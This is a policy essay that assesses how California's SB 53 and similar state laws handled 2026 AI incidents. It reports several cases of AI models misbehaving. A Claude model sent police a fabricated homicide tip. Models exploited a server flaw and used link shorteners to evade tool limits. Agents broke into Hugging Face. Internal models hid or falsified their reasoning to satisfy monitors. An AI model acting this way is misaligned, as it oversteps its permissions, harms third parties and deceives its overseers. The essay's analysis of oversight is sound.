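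Most of the dollar figures in the debate over these laws are forecasts. Measuring the actual costs would require developers' records of staff hours, legal fees and new hires, which companies have little reason to publish.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, may show what compliance costs, because such filings must describe the costs and risks that would matter to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists ten main takeaways about the company's finances, control and strategy, and the cost of complying with frontier AI laws is not among them. That is only weak evidence that the cost is small, because he chose what interested him, and a company of Anthropic's size would not need to itemise an expense of a few million dollars.

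His figures do show how little such an expense would matter to Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand and a cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. At the high end of the rough estimates, complying with all three state laws would take 5,000 hours of lawyers' time per state, $600,000 each for the regulators' budgets in New York and Illinois, and a $10 million audit. The total would be about $12.7 million a year, or 0.16% of Anthropic's annual cash flow at the first-half rate. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the same amount would be 2.5% of revenue. Records from a company of that size would be a much better test of whether the laws are light.

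The most detailed figures that developers published on their safety work in 2026 are about searching for incidents. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search had missed some transcripts, and the company found a fourth case in them in August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts with a simple filter, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged, and found no other cases as serious as the first four.

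SB 53 did not expressly require this search, and Anthropic did not say what it cost. If each review used ten cents of computation, the 9.2 million reviews would have cost $920,000, nearly twice as much as 5,000 hours of a lawyer's time. So finding incidents may cost far more than reporting them, and an estimate based only on reporting hours would omit most of the expense.

The evidence about investment is also incomplete. Anthropic, based in San Francisco, has raised $141 billion and went public during SB 53's first year, so the law did not deter investors from backing the largest developers. But the investors who criticised SB 53 worried about start-ups, and nobody knows how much start-ups would have raised without the law.

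### Which releases the law delayed

Developers held back several models in 2026, apparently by choice. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities advanced faster than safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September OpenAI said it would soon release the model broadly but at first limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

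SB 53 might have played some part in the delay. The law requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework. If OpenAI's framework ruled out releasing a model with such abilities before certain safeguards were ready, an early release would have been illegal. But OpenAI could have rewritten the framework, and Altman presented the delay as company policy.

The clearest case of government keeping a model from customers was the federal export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, which did not depend on any frontier AI law. Investors and executives complained that officials were deciding access case by case instead of setting rules. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). California's lawsuit against OpenAI also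 relies on older laws, in this case on unfair competition and public nuisance. Two of the year's heaviest legal burdens on frontier developers therefore came from general laws written for other purposes, and keeping frontier statutes light did not protect companies from them.

### Three events and the duties that applied

Three events in 2026 help show how much oversight the lighter laws provide. The last column of the table is a judgement about how officials and courts would have applied SB 1047, which never took effect.

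| Event | SB 53 | New York and Illinois laws, once in force | SB 1047 (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip | No report | No report | Probably no report |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | Publish any change to the legal framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Similar duty | Change allowed, but reasonable care still required |
| Companies keep powerful models for internal use | Follow own framework and send the state confidential summaries | Similar duties, plus a yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 | No ordinary use at unreasonable risk, and a yearly audit |

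### The false tip in Philadelphia

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

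One of the forms was for tips to the Philadelphia police. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, while carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, submitted invented information about an unsolved killing. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026)). The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it on October 7, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

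SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report of this incident. Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models, so this one may have taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the law only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below that threshold. Even if the law covered this model, the incident would probably not qualify, because nobody has reported an injury and the one kind of reportable incident that requires no harm involves a model deceiving its own developer, not the police.

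Some of the other actions came closer to the definition. When a model uses a link-shortening service to get past a limit on its tools, it defeats a control its developer set. But the law also requires both deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's description does not suggest either. New York copied California's definition and Illinois follows it closely, so their laws would probably treat these cases the same way.

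SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly. Its list included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, which describes the false tip well. But the model's action also had to demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and one fake tip could hardly have done that. The bill's $100 million cost threshold might have excluded a small model anyway. SB 1047 therefore probably would not have required a report of the tip, although its wording was never tested. It is less clear whether the bill would have covered the commands run on a server, since a similar action against critical infrastructure could do great damage.

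A shorter deadline would not have helped much either. SB 53's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and SB 1047's 72 hours would have begun when the developer learned of it, so neither limits how long an incident can go unnoticed. The fourth break-in that Anthropic found in August had happened in January, and even if it had been reportable, SB 53's 15 days would not have started until August. SB 53 does require developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, but it lets them decide how and how quickly to search.

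A report to California would not necessarily have reached Philadelphia either. Under SB 53, developers normally report to the state's emergency office, which may pass the reports on, but they are not generally required to tell the people or organisations affected. Laws on stolen personal data commonly require such notice. A similar duty for AI incidents would cost developers little, because they usually know whose website their model used, and it would have helped the Philadelphia police more than a report to officials in Sacramento.

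Urgent reports about every false form would overwhelm officials with trivial cases, so it is reasonable not to require them. But Anthropic says most of these actions reflect "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping, and the same behavior could be dangerous in a more capable model. Developers could report such patterns with little added paperwork in the summaries of internal risk that SB 53 already requires.

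Outside testers have also seen this behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)). Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute obtained this evidence through voluntary cooperation. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but not to use any.

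### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It had promised to hold back a model if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which contain a similar promise but no penalty for breaking it.

The company can still choose to pause. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying in November that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It had already delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. But outsiders can't hold the company to "may" as they could to a commitment. According to Mowshowitz, its October share filing indicates that it will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow development only if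 the whole industry does.

SB 53 did not prevent the February change, and might not have applied to it. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its older safety policy. The law binds the company to the compliance framework, so the commitment to pause was enforceable only if that framework included it. Even then, Anthropic could have removed the commitment by publishing the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

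A law that enforces a developer's own framework still constrains the developer, even though the developer can rewrite it. Until the developer changes the framework, it must follow the current text, so it can't quietly exempt one profitable model. A later change should not excuse an earlier breach. The developer must also publish its reasons for a change, so customers, employees and legislators can judge them. It can't delete the framework either, because the law requires it to keep explaining how it handles ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk.

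Because the justification is due within 30 days of a change, a developer could weaken its framework and release a model before explaining why. The public report due on the day of release would give some warning, but too late to influence the decision. Legislators could fix this by requiring public notice before any weakening takes effect. A 30-day notice would add almost no paperwork, though it could delay a release that depended on the change.

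Enforcing voluntary promises also gives companies a reason to promise less, and the Illinois audit might do the same. But despite the timing, competition is a likelier explanation for Anthropic's decision than SB 53, because the law's maximum fine of $1 million is tiny for such a company. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how executives come to fear that restraint means losing the lead.

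SB 1047 would also have let developers revise their frameworks, so in all likelihood it would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping the commitment. It differed in that its duty of reasonable care and its ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model did not depend on what the framework said. A court could have treated a weakened framework as evidence of carelessness. But it would also have compared the developer with its competitors, and that comparison would have offered little protection if they had all weakened their promises together. This is also a judgement, because no court ever applied the standard.

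### Models that stay inside the company

On November 24, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

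The sources are anonymous, and Mills does not say how many work at the two companies, so it is hard to tell how common these fears are. The evidence that powerful unreleased models exist is firmer. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased OpenAI models carried out the Hugging Face break-in. In August Anthropic also described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used "heavily" for coding, agent work and producing data. The company called it one of many exploratory versions and had no plans to release it (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)).

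SB 53 covers unreleased models to a considerable extent. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, even if it never releases the resulting model. In its framework, the developer must explain how it decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company and how it manages the risk that a model will evade oversight. The developer's confidential summaries to the state also cover these models.

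The public learns much less, because SB 53 requires a public report on a new model only when the developer deploys it, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. If companies decide that their strongest models are too dangerous to release, they will have to publish least about their most dangerous models. A company might even sell an unreleased model's results, such as a mathematical proof or a drug design, and argue that it had not made the model itself available to anyone.

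In the Axios report, Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. This may be directly relevant to SB 53 because it resembles the law's one kind of critical safety incident that does not require harm. If a model did this outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, the company had 15 days from discovery to tell the state. The anonymous descriptions are too general to show whether this happened.

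SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect safety staff who take their concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, but they do not protect disclosures to the press. An employee who believes that a model is dangerous even though the company is following its framework can go to the Attorney General if the danger is specific and substantial. But SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to stop the company from using the model.

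New York will require similar summaries from 2027, as will Illinois. From 2028, Illinois's auditors could check only whether a company obeys its own rules for internal models, but this would be the first regular outside check of this kind in any of the three states.

SB 1047 would have gone further, because its limits on using an unreasonably risky model inside the company might have barred staff from using one for everyday coding. It would have allowed testing to continue, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped, but would have required the developer to take reasonable care during the tests. Judging whether the bill would have restricted any particular model in 2026 requires facts that only the companies have. An annual audit would have given the state a better chance of learning them.

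### The case for having started with lighter laws

The strongest defence of SB 53 is that it legally requires companies to follow the safety plans they publish. Before 2026, a company that ignored its plan risked mainly bad publicity. In a post on its SB 53 framework, Anthropic argued that lying about compliance should be an explicit violation of the law, and in California it now is. The law also makes voluntary disclosures more believable. Anthropic did not have to publish its October report, but a materially false statement in it about catastrophic risk would have been illegal unless the company had made it reasonably and in good faith. California has not yet enforced the law against anyone, which weakens this defence.

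Supporters also value SB 53 as a source of evidence. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study of the law by Ziosi and co-authors, argues that California's experience can inform federal policy and that governments elsewhere face many of the same questions. So far, though, most of what the public knows about the year's incidents has come from companies' voluntary reports, outside testers, journalists and an investigation by the Attorney General. California officials may have learned a good deal more from the confidential summaries. The first anonymised reports on incidents and whistleblowers, due in January 2027, will give outsiders some basis for judging whether they did.

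A heavier law might also have discouraged companies from looking for problems. Reporting duties begin at discovery, so a developer that expects a large penalty for each incident has a reason not to search 481 million transcripts. This is a serious objection to harsh penalties, but it does not justify letting developers decide whether to search. A law could require regular searches and be lenient with companies that promptly report what they find.

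Finally, legislators can tighten a light law once they see where it fails. Only ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, Illinois enacted the audit requirement that California had dropped. Some of the companies involved want legislators to move faster. Amodei, whose company had supported SB 53, wrote in June that transparency alone was no longer enough (The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*).

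Whether tightening the laws works depends on how quickly it happens. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the year after they pass, so a bill introduced in December 2026 would probably not apply until January 2028, about 18 months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If frontier training computation keeps doubling every six months, it will have grown about eightfold in those 18 months.
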